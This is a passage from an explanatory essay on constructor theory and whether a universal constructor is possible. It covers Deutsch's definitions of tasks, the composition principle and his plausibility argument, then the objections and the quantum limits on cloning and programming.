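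Public money has mostly gone to other work. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but GiveWell found no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing then. In Britain the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk research, now has a programme called Universal Fabricators. A machine could reasonably be called a universal fabricator if it made a wide class of materials, and still fall far short of a universal constructor.

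## Constructor theory and the case that a universal constructor is possible

Drexler and Smalley had no general principle that could settle what an assembler could make. Deutsch thinks people have argued mostly from intuition about molecular assemblers and several other subjects, including controlled fusion and quantum computers. Known physics can show that something is impossible, for instance because it would create energy, but it can't show that something is possible until somebody designs a machine that does it. Deutsch hopes constructor theory will supply principles that can show this without a design.

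### Laws about what could happen

Physicists usually start from an initial state and laws of motion and work out what happens next. Constructor theory would instead state the laws of physics as claims about which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. Deutsch and Marletto (2025), in *Constructor theory of time*, add that a transformation counts as possible only if there is no limit on how accurately it can be caused.

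Suppose an inventor asks why his perpetual motion machine doesn't run. One could answer that an axle puts too little torque on a wheel, or that the machine would violate the conservation of energy. Both answers are true, but if he hears only the first, he may spend years improving the axle without realizing that no design can work.

Deutsch thinks the usual statement of conservation laws hides their real content. An isolated crystal keeps both its energy and its arrangement of atoms, but only energy is a conserved quantity. The difference is that a machine could rearrange the atoms, while nothing could change the crystal's energy without using up energy from somewhere else. In constructor theory, conservation of energy means that every task that would change the total energy of its substrates is impossible. This also rules out a machine that supplies energy forever while its own energy becomes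 more and more negative. The usual law rules out such a machine only when combined with the fact that energy has a lower limit.

The principles of constructor theory would constrain quantum theory and relativity, as the conservation of energy constrains theories of particular forces. Quantum theory and relativity would still describe what exists and how it behaves. If it is a true principle that some task is possible, then no law can forbid that task, including laws that nobody has discovered. This matters for universal constructors, which must be able to do whatever any possible constructor can do, under laws that we only partly know.

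### Tasks

Deutsch defines a task as a set of pairs, each consisting of an input state and an allowed output state. Take a substrate with states $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, and the task

$$\{p \to q,\; q \to r,\; q \to s\}.$$

A constructor for this task must turn $p$ into $q$ and $q$ into either $r$ or $s$. If it receives $s$, which is not among the inputs, it may do anything. Swapping the task's inputs and outputs gives its transpose, $\{q \to p,\; r \to q,\; s \to q\}$. A task can be possible when its transpose is not. For instance, a machine can turn work entirely into heat, but the second law of thermodynamics forbids turning heat entirely into work with no other effect.

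In later papers, Deutsch and Marletto pair sets of states, which they call attributes, instead of single states. This suits most practical tasks, since someone who wants hot water doesn't care where each molecule is.

A task can refer only to the properties of things, not to their names or places. Turning any structure with the Eiffel Tower's design into a billion toy models of itself can therefore be a task, but turning the Eiffel Tower in particular into them cannot. The task must also specify the energy source and the waste.

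The laws of chemistry already take this form. Three molecules of hydrogen ($\mathrm{H_2}$) and one of nitrogen ($\mathrm{N_2}$) cannot yield three molecules of ammonia ($\mathrm{NH_3}$), because that would take nine hydrogen atoms and there are only six. No catalyst can change this, so chemists can state the law without mentioning catalysts. Deutsch wants the laws in the rest of physics to likewise refer to tasks and leave out the constructors that perform them.

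A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could retain the ability to perform it again. A task can be possible even if nobody ever performs it or knows how. Deutsch argues that people with the right knowledge could perform any possible task as accurately as they liked, because an obstacle that no knowledge could ever overcome would itself be a law of nature, and the task would then be impossible by definition.

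This makes it harder than it sounds to establish that a task is possible, because laws have consequences that nobody has noticed. It follows from the rule of Conway's Game of Life that no machine can build a kynnös patch, but half a century passed before anyone proved it. So if no known law appears to forbid a task, that is only weak evidence that the task is possible.

Under Deutsch's definition, a machine's task is also impossible if the laws would let the machine keep working once it existed but allow no way to make one from naturally occurring resources. He calls a task "pharaonic" when it includes making the machine and gathering the materials, after the biblical pharaoh who forced the Israelites to find their own materials for bricks. A universal constructor would not need to be able to make an object like the kynnös patch, since making one is not a possible task.

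### Turning over a coin

Deutsch illustrates the role of accuracy with the task of turning over a coin. Let $M(\text{heads})$ be the set of all states in which the coin lies at rest with heads up, and $M(\text{tails})$ the same for tails. The task $\mathcal{A}$ contains every pair

$$h \to t, \qquad h \in M(\text{heads}),\; t \in M(\text{tails}),$$

so the machine may start with the coin in any heads state and leave it in any tails state. No conservation law or law of motion forbids this, and Deutsch assumes for the sake of argument that the task is possible.

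A real machine will still fall short of it. The machine has to give the coin kinetic energy to move it and take that energy back to stop it, and some of the energy escapes as heat. The task as written includes no energy supply and nowhere for heat to go. Random thermal motion also affects the coin, so there is always a small probability that it doesn't finish tails up.

Deutsch therefore defines a family of more lenient tasks, $\mathcal{A}_\epsilon$. The number $\epsilon$ limits how much energy the machine may waste and how far the coin may be from the states that $\mathcal{A}$ requires. One way to write the condition on the output is

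$$\langle \hat{P}_{\text{tails}} \rangle \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

where the left side is the probability of finding the coin tails up. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the machine has to leave the coin in a state that would turn out tails at least 99% of the time. At $\epsilon = 0$ the task is $\mathcal{A}$ itself, which no real machine can perform. To call $\mathcal{A}$ possible is to say that the laws of physics allow some machine to reach any value of $\epsilon$ above zero.

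A machine that meets the 99% standard today will eventually wear out, so strictly speaking it isn't a constructor even for $\mathcal{A}_{0.01}$. Deutsch solves this by treating the machine itself as the substrate of another task, which is to make it turn a coin this accurately and leave it able to do so again.

Under this definition, a task can be impossible even though machines perform it very well. If a law prevented any machine from turning over coins with an error rate below one in a billion, turning over a coin would be an impossible task. A possible task may require a better machine for each improvement in accuracy, and it remains possible even if nobody ever builds the best ones. Since no perfect constructor can exist, the claim that a universal constructor is possible can only mean that the laws of physics allow ever closer approximations to one.

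Marletto and colleagues show how to express the idea of a constructor within quantum theory. A constructor $C$ and a substrate interact through a fixed reversible operation $U$. Let $X$ be the substrate's input states and $Y$ its output states. For $C$ to be a constructor, it must have a set of states $W$ such that

$$U(W \otimes X) \subseteq W \otimes Y.$$

If $C$ starts in $W$, it turns the input into the output and is still in $W$ afterwards, so it can do this again. Waseem's Oxford doctoral thesis, *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2024), discusses a simple example with two qubits, the quantum version of bits, and an operation that flips the second qubit if the first is 1. When the first qubit is 1, it turns the second from 0 into 1 and stays 1, so it is a constructor for that task, but when it is 0 it does nothing. Whether something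 is a constructor therefore depends on its state as well as on what kind of thing it is.

### Combining tasks

Building anything complicated means combining many simpler tasks. Two tasks can be performed side by side on separate substrates, or one after the other on the same substrate. Deutsch calls a network of tasks regular if every possible output of one task is an allowed input for the next. Under his composition principle, every regular network of possible tasks is itself a possible task. Without this principle, machines might be able to make every part of a car and join any two parts, but still be unable to make the car.

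The principle is plausible because there is no limit on how accurately a possible task can be performed. If a network consists of 1,000 tasks in a row, and each fails once in 100,000 attempts, the whole network fails about 1% of the time. Making each step ten times more reliable makes the network about ten times more reliable, and this can be done if every step is a possible task.

Timing is another difficulty. If two machines work side by side and one takes much longer, the other's product may spoil while it waits. Deutsch answers that there will always be some other way to get the same result, or some way to synchronise the machines. For example, the finished product could be moved so fast that it ages more slowly, as relativity predicts.

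Waseem proves a version of the composition principle in a formal system he developed with Bob Coecke and three others for *Constructor Theory as Process Theory* (2024). If $C$ is a constructor for one task and $D$ for another, then $C$ and $D$ together are a constructor for the combination, because each still works afterwards. The proof assumes $C$ and $D$ exist and work perfectly. It doesn't show that approximate machines can always be improved enough, or that the world contains the materials to build them.

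The composition principle is therefore a substantial claim about the physical world. Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) describes it as a tacit assumption of both thermodynamics and information theory. According to Marletto and colleagues, the principle implies that the laws of motion set no limit on how deeply a computer can nest calculations, and that the early universe supplied raw materials from which constructors could form. Deutsch admits that the principle may be only approximately true.

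The converse of the principle is false, because impossible tasks can combine into a possible one. Raising a weight with no energy supply is impossible, and so is lowering one with nowhere for the energy to go. But a machine can lower one weight while raising an equal one.

### Deutsch's definition

Deutsch requires that a universal constructor can be programmed to perform every task that any other possible programmable constructor can be programmed to perform. Whether any machine can meet this standard depends on what counts as being able to perform a task, and in particular on what resources the machine may use.

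Computer scientists face the same problem. Imitation takes extra steps and memory on every run, and no design is best at everything, so if the definition of each calculation limited time and memory, there would be no universal computer. The definition therefore has to allow the universal computer as much of both as it needs.

A constructor can meet a stricter standard because it has to build the specialised machine only once. Suppose a specialised machine takes 1,000 steps per run, and a universal computer imitating it takes 1,000,000. A constructor that spends $c$ steps building the machine takes $c + 1{,}000N$ steps for $N$ runs, so its average approaches 1,000 steps per run as $N$ grows. Deutsch therefore defines the repertoire of a programmable constructor $P$ as the tasks it can be programmed to perform "up to a constant amount of naturally-occurring resources". The constant $c(P, \mathcal{A})$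 depends on the machine and the task, but not on the inputs or how often the machine performs the task.

But the constant has no upper limit. Deutsch thinks that the simplest constructor able to make one Higgs particle from hydrogen may be a particle accelerator kilometres across. A universal constructor instructed to make a Higgs particle would first have to build something like that. A machine could therefore meet the definition even if it took a million years and a huge amount of material to make its first copy of some small object.

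The specialised machine may itself have to build another machine, and so on. Deutsch classifies tasks by how many levels of construction they require, and conjectures that no universal constructor ever needs more than some fixed number of levels. He also argues that universal constructors do not come in separate classical and quantum kinds. If a quantum universal constructor is possible, robots that work by classical physics could presumably build one, and its repertoire would then be part of theirs.

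### The plausibility argument

Deutsch argues that it is plausible that a universal constructor can exist. His argument runs as follows:

1. Take any constructor that human engineers could build if someone gave them instructions.
2. Someone could presumably translate those instructions into a program for robots that can handle objects as humans do.
3. Such a robot, $R$, could be programmed to build any other such robot, so its repertoire includes every task that humans could achieve.
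4. If $R$ is not a universal constructor, there must be some possible task $\mathcal{A}$ that humans could not achieve.
5. Performing $\mathcal{A}$ presumably requires knowledge that some naturally occurring non-human beings could create.
6. By the same reasoning, those beings could build a robot, $R'$, with $\mathcal{A}$ in its repertoire.
7. $R$ and $R'$, with a device that sends each job to the right robot, form one programmable constructor that has both repertoires.
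8. It seems implausible that the laws of nature would forbid humans and those beings from cooperating in this way.

Translating instructions into a program is hard because engineers use judgement to fill the gaps that instructions leave. But engineers are physical systems, and Deutsch holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, so a robot's computer could in principle supply the same judgement. A robot with all the judgement of a human engineer, however, might also be able to refuse the job, and then it wouldn't be a programmable constructor. The argument therefore requires robots that have the engineers' knowledge but can't refuse to use it.

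The claim that $R$ could do everything humans could achieve is the strongest part of the argument. Humans could by definition carry out every task in this class, so each one can be reached starting from human hands and simple tools. $R$ would have to follow very long chains of tasks, building mines and furnaces before it could build anything advanced, so the claim relies on the composition principle. Its worn parts would also need replacing, which robots of this kind could do for each other.

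The argument is weaker for tasks beyond human ability. If $\mathcal{A}$ is possible, there must be some chain from naturally occurring things to a constructor for $\mathcal{A}$. The argument also needs the assumption that this chain passes through beings who understand what they are doing and could write it down as a program.

It is also unclear what such beings could build that $R$ could not. If they could send humans the plans for $R'$ and for every tool needed to make it, $R$ might be able to build $R'$ by itself. In that case $\mathcal{A}$ would already have been in $R$'s repertoire. $R'$ adds something only if making it requires a tool that no machine built by humans could ever make, and Deutsch gives no example of such a tool.

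Combining the two robots seems less of a problem. Tasks don't refer to places, so even if the beings live far away, it is enough that a copy of $R'$ could exist near $R$. The robots might need very different surroundings, but that is an engineering problem, which can be solved unless some law of physics prevents it.

The most serious difficulty is that the argument would not prove a universal constructor possible even if every step were correct. It shows only that if $R$ is not universal, a more capable machine, made from $R$ and $R'$, is possible. That machine may not be universal either, and the same reasoning would then produce a still more capable one. A universal constructor follows only if this series ends, and it may not, just as there is no largest whole number.

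Turing did not face this difficulty, because every machine his universal machine had to imitate has a finite table in the same format. Closing the gap for constructors would need something similar, such as a proof that a finite set of machines can together perform every possible task, or build a machine that can. Deutsch could also adopt the existence of a universal constructor as a principle, as he already proposes for computers, but that would assume the answer. He instead conjectures that it can be proved from principles we have other reasons to accept, and he offers the argument about robots only as a reason to find it plausible.

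### How large it would have to be

In the same paper, published in *Synthese* in 2013, Deutsch points out that if a universal constructor is possible, there must be a smallest one. He leaves its size open. If it were the size of a molecule, it might become "the centrepiece of nanotechnology". If it were much larger, general-purpose nanotechnology would always depend on large machines to control and support it. He also wonders whether it would be just a curiosity, like the simplest Turing machine, or would quickly become the most common pattern of matter in the universe.

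By June 2026 he had taken a position, writing with Marletto and colleagues that a universal constructor is "necessarily a macroscopic device" and that, unlike a universal computer, it isn't made from elementary building blocks comparable to bits. They also require the machine to supply and maintain itself. This is stricter than his 2012 condition, which required only that a task use a constant amount of naturally occurring resources.

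They do not derive the claim about size or estimate how large the machine would be. Self-sufficiency can't be the whole reason, because a bacterium finds its own energy and materials and repairs itself, and it is microscopic. The reason would have to be that combining self-sufficiency with an unlimited repertoire takes more equipment than fits into something small. For details they cite Deutsch's paper "The Universal Constructor", listed as in preparation, which does not seem to have come out by early October 2026.

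If they are right, then by Deutsch's earlier reasoning no molecular assembler could be a universal constructor by itself. Assemblers could still be parts of one, with larger machinery providing the vacuum, cold and molecules they need. A universal constructor might also grow from something small, as a tree grows from a seed, though the seed itself isn't a constructor because it is used up in the process.

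There has been less progress on whether a universal constructor can exist. Marletto and colleagues write that they "expect that a proof exists" that non-universal constructors could build a universal one under no-design laws, meaning laws that do not already contain the designs of organisms or machines. This goes beyond the 2012 conjecture because it would also explain how the first universal constructor could arise. But it is still an expectation, and elsewhere in the paper they write "assuming that a universal constructor is allowed in our universe". In August 2026, the *About Us* page of the research group's Constructor Theory website still presented the existence of a universal constructor as a question.

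Vedral, one of the three co-authors, is less cautious in his blog post *A Kibitzer in the Game of Constructors*. He writes that constructors can by definition build anything the laws of physics don't prohibit, and imagines pressing a button to get a burger, a house or a car. In Deutsch's terms, only a universal constructor fits this description, and defining such a machine does not show that it can exist.

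### Why humans don't qualify

Humans can make a vast range of things, and Deutsch thinks they could presumably build a universal constructor. But he guesses that neither a person nor human civilisation as a whole comes close to being one, because nobody can program people to carry out arbitrary instructions indefinitely, and people may not want to carry them out.

Deutsch tests this by imagining a message from space. He asks whether, for each possible task, there could be a message that, followed by the right inputs and some raw materials, would make humanity reliably perform the task and then be ready for the next message. The instructions might be clear enough, but the message would also have to make us obey, perhaps by threatening to destroy us or offering the secret of immortality. He doubts that either would be enough, since the message would also have to keep our ideas from developing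 in ways that made us unwilling to obey the next one. The senders might trick us into building a more obedient universal constructor that then destroyed us, but he doubts that they could do that reliably.

This is consistent with Deutsch's plausibility argument, which concerns what engineers could build if they followed instructions, not whether they would follow them. The reasoning relies on human creativity and identifies no limit on human abilities. If he is right, humans fail to meet the definition of a universal constructor only because they can't be programmed.

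### Can anyone test the principles?

The principles of constructor theory constrain other laws rather than predict what any particular object will do. Some philosophers object that no experiment can refute such a principle. In the 1920s, experiments on beta decay, a form of radioactivity, showed that the detected products had less total energy than the original nucleus. This seemed to contradict the conservation of energy, until Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle was carrying off the missing energy. It seems a defender could always save a principle in this way.

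Deutsch replies that any scientific theory can be saved in this way, because every test relies on assumptions about instruments and other laws. The important question is whether the new assumption is a good explanation in its own right. Pauli's particle, now called the antineutrino, soon helped explain other observations. Later experiments on beta decay did lead physicists to give up a different principle, that nature treats left and right alike.

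Others object that a principle is less fundamental than an ordinary law because it does not explain what brings about the regularity it describes. Deutsch answers that no theory explains everything it refers to, and that principles help physicists discover new laws because they contain truths that the known laws leave out.

His reply about testing works well for principles that rule something out, since one good counterexample refutes them, but it helps much less with claims that something is possible. If nobody managed to build a universal constructor in the next thousand years, a supporter could blame a lack of knowledge. Refuting the claim that one is possible would require a well-tested law that forbids it. Evidence against the principles behind a future proof would only remove a reason to believe the claim.

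The tests so far concern information and heat. The best known is a proposed experiment named after Sougato Bose, Marletto and Vedral. Two masses of roughly a billionth of a gram would each be in a quantum superposition of two places and would interact only through gravity. If they became entangled, gravity could not be purely classical. This inference assumes locality, meaning no action at a distance, and the interoperability of information, the constructor-theory principle that any two systems that can carry information can also carry it jointly.

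As of June 2026 nobody had performed the experiment. Marletto and colleagues acknowledge that it would test interoperability only indirectly. If the masses did not become entangled, the principle might be wrong, but gravity might also be classical, or physicists might have misunderstood how quantum gravity behaves. If they did become entangled, the result would support constructor theory only modestly, because a narrower version of the same test follows from ordinary quantum information theory.

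A quantum homogeniser is a row of qubits all prepared in the same state. Another qubit meets them one at a time, partly swapping states with each, and ends up close to the state they started in. Although every step is reversible, Violaris (2024) shows in *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* that the homogeniser can work in a cycle to turn qubits from a definite state into a random one, but not the other way round. A team led by Marco Genovese demonstrated this kind of irreversibility in an experiment that used a homogeniser and single photons.

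The result shows that a possible task can have an impossible transpose even when the underlying laws are reversible, as constructor theory requires. But ordinary quantum theory predicts the same result, so a result that contradicted constructor theory would also have contradicted quantum theory.

None of this work tests whether a universal constructor can exist. Marletto and colleagues suggest using programmable nanorobots or cells to look for a threshold between universal constructors and other programmable constructors, but do not describe an experiment.

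### Locality against composition

Waseem raises a more technical objection in his thesis, which appeared online in 2026. He argues that in quantum theory, the composition principle conflicts with constructor theory's principle of locality. The locality principle requires a way of describing any two systems such that if one is in state $x$ and the other in state $y$, the state of the pair is $(x, y)$.

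The standard form of quantum theory does not satisfy this, because an entangled pair has a joint state that no list of separate states can express. Deutsch relies instead on a formulation that he and Patrick Hayden published in 2000. It gives each qubit a descriptor, a short list of matrices that records how the possible measurements on that qubit have changed since the start. The description of a pair is then just the two descriptors, even if the qubits are entangled.

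Waseem considers one circuit with a single qubit and another, quite separate, with two. In the first, the qubit passes through an operation that swaps two of its basic measurements. Its descriptor changes from $(\sigma_x, \sigma_z)$ to $(\sigma_z, \sigma_x)$, where both matrices are $2 \times 2$. The descriptors in the second circuit consist of $4 \times 4$ matrices, because the size depends on the number of qubits in the system. If someone now treats the two circuits as one system, all the matrices have to be $8 \times 8$, and the first qubit's descriptor becomes

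$$(\sigma_z \otimes I_4,\; \sigma_x \otimes I_4),$$

where $I_4$ is the $4 \times 4$ identity matrix.

The three original descriptors together do not correctly describe the whole, even though the circuits never interact. Waseem concludes that constructor theorists must give up one of the two principles or find a formulation of quantum theory that satisfies both.

The objection seems weaker than this conclusion suggests. The old and new descriptors of the first qubit differ only by the factor $I_4$, which leaves the other two qubits alone, and they give the same probabilities for every measurement on the first qubit. Also, the composition principle concerns which tasks are possible, and running two separate circuits side by side is clearly possible in quantum theory. The failure is in a rule for combining separately derived descriptions.

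Describing every qubit from the start as part of one large system could avoid the failure. But that means deciding in advance how large the system is, which is awkward for a theory meant to underlie quantum theory. Waseem's objection still needs an answer on this point.

Waseem would keep composition and drop locality, and he shows that an existing diagrammatic form of quantum theory fits the rest of the framework without locality. The plausibility argument for a universal constructor could still hold, because it relies on long chains of construction and does not directly use the rule about pairs of states. Deutsch is unlikely to accept dropping locality, since he considers it necessary for combining tasks into networks.

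## What quantum theory forbids and allows

Constructor theorists want their principles to constrain quantum theory. Several physicists have instead argued that quantum theory rules out machines that reproduce themselves or build whatever they are told to. Most of these arguments concern perfect machines. But in constructor theory, a task is possible if machines can perform it with arbitrarily small error, so such an argument rules out a universal constructor only if it also shows that the error cannot fall below some minimum above zero.

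### Wigner's count

The physicist Eugene Wigner argued in 1961, in *The Probability of the Existence of a Self-Reproducing Unit*, that quantum theory gives a self-reproducing organism essentially no chance of existing. Suppose that an organism has $N$ perfectly distinguishable states. Quantum theory then describes its condition by a list of $N$ complex numbers, written $|\psi\rangle$. The organism meets some food in a state $|w\rangle$, and reproduction turns the food into a second organism and some leftovers, $|r\rangle$:

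$$S\,|\psi\rangle|w\rangle = |\psi\rangle|\psi\rangle|r\rangle.$$

The matrix $S$ represents the interaction between organism and food. If the leftovers have $R$ distinguishable states, the food must have $NR$, since it becomes both the offspring and the leftovers.

Wigner asked whether any $|\psi\rangle$, $|w\rangle$ and $|r\rangle$ satisfy this equation for a given $S$. *Replication and Evolution of Quantum Species* explains that the three states contain $N + NR + R$ unknown numbers. The equation imposes $N \times N \times R$ conditions, one for each component in which its two sides must agree. With $N = R = 10$, there are 1,000 conditions and 120 unknowns. With $N = R = 1{,}000$, there are a billion conditions and about a million unknowns, and a real organism has vastly more states than that.

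Conditions can outnumber unknowns and still have a solution if they are related in the right way. Wigner's argument depends on assuming that they aren't. The laws of quantum mechanics determine $S$, but nobody could calculate it for an organism, so he treated it as a random matrix. In that case, he wrote, "it would be a miracle" if the conditions held. He also called the argument "not truly conclusive", according to *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009).

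Organisms exist, so Wigner took the result as a sign that quantum mechanics was incomplete. *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?* (Fong, 1966) reports Wigner's suggestion that physics might need new concepts such as consciousness. Wigner believed at the time that consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement, and *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013) suggests that a failure of quantum mechanics to explain life fit this view.

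### Marletto's reply

Marletto objects that Wigner's argument would also rule out any machine that makes something specialised out of raw materials. A random interaction between a factory and a heap of ore wouldn't produce cars, yet car factories don't need new laws of physics. The interactions that make cars or bacteria are unusual among all the interactions one could write down, but they need not have the design of the product built into them.

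This raises the question of where the design is, if it is not in the laws. Marletto defines no-design laws by two conditions. They concern generic resources, meaning things that exist in effectively unlimited numbers, such as water, photons and small organic molecules:

- Generic resources can perform only a few simple tasks, and only to limited accuracy.
- Generic resources acting on one another cannot directly produce a good constructor for anything more complicated.

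Laws of physics would have the design of bacteria built in if they made bacteria as common as water, or if they included a force that imprinted the arrangement of a bacterium's atoms on nearby matter. Marletto argues that quantum theory has no biological design built in.

Under such laws, an accurate self-reproducer has to build its offspring through many simple steps, none of them specific to the organism, so it must store the order of the steps in a recipe. Because every machine wears out, the organism has to renew both its machinery and the recipe before they fail. It can rebuild the machinery by following the recipe, but rebuilding the recipe the same way would take a second recipe, which would also need renewing, and so on without end. The organism must therefore copy the recipe blindly, one small unit at a time.

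Copying for many generations also requires error correction, which works only if the units are digital, meaning that they can take only a few separate values. A copier can then correct a slightly wrong unit by moving it to the nearest allowed value. In a continuous range every value is allowed, so the copier can't detect the error. The units must also be simple enough to count as generic resources, or the organism would need a further recipe for making them. DNA's four building blocks meet both requirements.

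The recipe controls a sequence of ordinary interactions whose combined effect is the unusual matrix $S$, which Wigner thought only specially tailored laws could produce.

Marletto checks this with a model in which qubits represent both the recipe and the machinery. To copy the recipe, the machine uses a controlled-NOT, which flips a blank qubit if the corresponding recipe qubit is 1. To build the offspring, it performs a construction operation that depends on the recipe. Quantum theory allows both operations because neither has to turn two distinguishable starting states into the same final state. The raw materials start in one of relatively few orderly states, while the waste can end up in any of an enormous number.

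The model assumes the construction operation rather than deriving it from the forces between atoms, so it shows that quantum theory allows self-reproduction in principle, but not how any particular set of molecules would do it. This gap matters less than it would for a machine nobody has seen, because bacteria already reproduce themselves.

Marletto also leaves open the question in Wigner's title, how probable life is, and argues only that life could begin without a designer. In a stable environment with plenty of resources, crude replicators such as short strands of RNA need to leave only one viable offspring each on average for natural selection to start, and they are simple enough to form by chance.

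The mathematician John Baez had made a different objection in 1989. Wigner fixed in advance how to divide the system into organism, offspring and leftovers. Baez proved that if one may choose the division afterwards, almost every interaction copies some single state, given a suitable starting state for the food. Marletto doesn't think this rescues self-reproduction. Wigner could reply that the suitable starting state is infinitely rare, and an organism that could exist in only one exact state could not evolve.

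Wigner's argument does not rule out a universal constructor, since it would also rule out the self-reproduction of bacteria. Marletto's reply doesn't show that a universal constructor is possible, because it is about self-reproducers, which only need to be able to make very few things.

### Copying an unknown state

The no-cloning theorem does set a firm limit. No single fixed interaction can copy several different states and all their combinations. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek proved this in 1982, and Dennis Dieks found it independently. Wigner had come close. *Notes on a Paulian Idea* quotes him as saying that there must be many states "all of which represent a living organism", and he would have found the limit had he asked whether one interaction could copy all of them and their combinations. A review of his essay in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014) expresses shock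 at how narrowly he missed it.

The proof uses the overlap of two states, written $\langle\phi|\psi\rangle$. The overlap is 0 if a measurement can always tell the states apart (such states are called orthogonal), and its size is 1 if they are the same state. Overlaps don't change as an isolated system evolves.

Suppose a machine starts in state $|M\rangle$ and copies any state onto a blank:

$$|\psi\rangle|0\rangle|M\rangle \to |\psi\rangle|\psi\rangle|M_\psi\rangle, \qquad |\phi\rangle|0\rangle|M\rangle \to |\phi\rangle|\phi\rangle|M_\phi\rangle.$$

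The overlap of the two starting arrangements must equal the overlap of the two final ones, so

$$\langle\phi|\psi\rangle = \langle\phi|\psi\rangle^2\,\langle M_\phi|M_\psi\rangle.$$

Either $\langle\phi|\psi\rangle = 0$, or dividing by it gives $1 = \langle\phi|\psi\rangle\langle M_\phi|M_\psi\rangle$. No overlap is larger than 1 in size, so both factors must have size 1, and the two states are the same. If the states had an overlap of 0.9, for example, the machine's final states would need an overlap of about 1.11. One machine can therefore copy two different states perfectly only if they are orthogonal.

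The controlled-NOT operation correctly copies a qubit in state 0 or 1. If the qubit is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, however, the operation produces an entangled pair rather than two separate qubits, each in that superposition.

Copying an arbitrary unknown state is impossible even if small errors are allowed, so it is an impossible task in Deutsch's sense. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery described a machine for copying an unknown qubit, each of whose copies passes a test for the original state with probability 5/6. Other physicists later proved that no machine can do better.

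A universal constructor is compatible with the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying unknown quantum states. It need only do what other possible constructors can do, and none of them can copy such states. It can still copy its own description, because the letters of a digital description are orthogonal states, and Marletto and colleagues note that quantum theory allows a set of states to be copied if and only if they are all orthogonal. The theorem applies only to unknown states, so a machine with a written recipe for a quantum state can prepare any number of copies.

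The no-cloning theorem prevents a constructor from copying the exact quantum state of an arbitrary object. It would instead have to reproduce a property that many states share, which is enough for most purposes.

### Programs for quantum operations

A constructor has to follow its description as well as copy it. In *Programmable quantum gate arrays* (1997), Nielsen and Chuang asked whether a fixed quantum device could carry out any operation on some data, given a program stored in a second quantum system. Counting parameters suggested that it might, because an operation on $m$ qubits takes $2^{2m}$ real numbers to specify, and the state of a program register with $2m$ qubits takes almost twice as many.

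They proved that it can't be done exactly. Let the program $|P\rangle$ make the device perform operation $U_p$ on the data $|d\rangle$, and let $|Q\rangle$ make it perform a different operation, $U_q$:

$$|d\rangle|P\rangle \to U_p|d\rangle\,|P'\rangle, \qquad |d\rangle|Q\rangle \to U_q|d\rangle\,|Q'\rangle.$$

The states $|P'\rangle$ and $|Q'\rangle$ are what remains of the programs. Comparing two inputs for the same program shows that the remains can't depend on the data. Since overlaps stay the same,

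$$\langle Q|P\rangle = \langle Q'|P'\rangle\,\langle d|U_q^\dagger U_p|d\rangle,$$

where $U_q^\dagger$ undoes $U_q$. Suppose $\langle Q'|P'\rangle$ is not zero. Dividing by it leaves an expression on the left that doesn't depend on $d$, so $\langle d|U_q^\dagger U_p|d\rangle$ must be the same for all data. That happens only if $U_p$ and $U_q$ are the same operation, apart from a phase factor that no measurement can detect. For different operations, then, $\langle Q'|P'\rangle = 0$, and the equation gives $\langle Q|P\rangle = 0$ as well.

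Every distinct operation therefore needs its own orthogonal program. A register with 1,000 distinguishable states can hold exact programs for at most 1,000 operations. A single qubit can be rotated by any angle, so it has infinitely many possible operations, and no finite register can hold exact programs for all of them.

Nielsen and Chuang found a way round the theorem with a device that works only some of the time. It uses quantum teleportation and, for an operation on $m$ qubits, succeeds with probability $1/2^{2m}$, which is one in four for a single qubit and about one in a million for ten. A measurement shows whether it has succeeded. A failed attempt usually applies the wrong operation to the data, and even a successful one uses up the program, so the device isn't a constructor.

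Vlasov, in *Classical programmability is enough for quantum circuits universality in approximate sense*, showed that a programmable device can perform every operation if a small error is allowed, and that its programs can be entirely classical. The theorem suggests why, since it requires programs for different operations to be orthogonal, and orthogonal states are the ones a machine can copy. A constructor can therefore both follow its description and copy it for its offspring.

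Later researchers worked out how long the programs have to be. The error $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that any test could find between the operation the device performs and the intended one. Yang, Renner and Chiribella (2020), in *Optimal universal programming of unitary gates*, showed that for a system with $d$ distinguishable states, the smallest program needs about

$$\frac{d^2-1}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

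qubits when $\epsilon$ is small. The best previous method needed about twice as many, and the best previous lower bound was far below both.

The formula holds because an accurate device barely disturbs its program, so one can recover the program and use it again. Yang and colleagues proved that $m$ uses have a total error of at most $4m\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so a program can be used roughly $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ times. That is enough for an experimenter to measure each of the operation's $d^2-1$ parameters to a precision of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The program must therefore contain at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits per parameter.

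For a single qubit, each tenfold reduction in error adds only about five qubits to the program. This number rises steeply with the size of the system, reaching about 1.7 million for an arbitrary operation on ten qubits. Most useful operations need much shorter programs, since the program can list the elementary steps that produce them. If the machine has ten kinds of step and each acts on one of 100 ordered pairs of qubits, a list of 1,000 steps takes about 10,000 bits.

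Yang and colleagues also claimed that classical programs have to be twice as long as quantum ones, but Hashimoto, Yoshida and Murao (2026) showed in *Barycentric programming* that they don't if the program may be random. Suppose the device has to rotate a qubit's phase by some angle and has labels for 1,000 evenly spaced angles. Always choosing the nearest label gives an error of up to about 1.6 in 1,000. Choosing at random between the two nearest, with probabilities that make the average angle correct, reduces the error to at most about 2.5 in a million. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that, to leading order, this method uses the shortest possible program for any smooth family of operations.

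The saving may not carry over to a constructor, which must be able to repeat its task. If it stored and reused one randomly chosen label, it would make the same small mistake every time, and the mistakes would add up. It could use a longer program instead, since doubling a program's length doesn't change which tasks are possible.

The no-programming theorem therefore doesn't bar a universal constructor. For any system with finitely many distinguishable states, a finite program can achieve any chosen accuracy short of perfection. The constructor just needs a tape with no fixed limit on its length, as Turing's universal machine does. Systems with infinitely many distinguishable states need a separate argument, probably one that assumes a limit on their energy.

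### Pati and Braunstein's constructor

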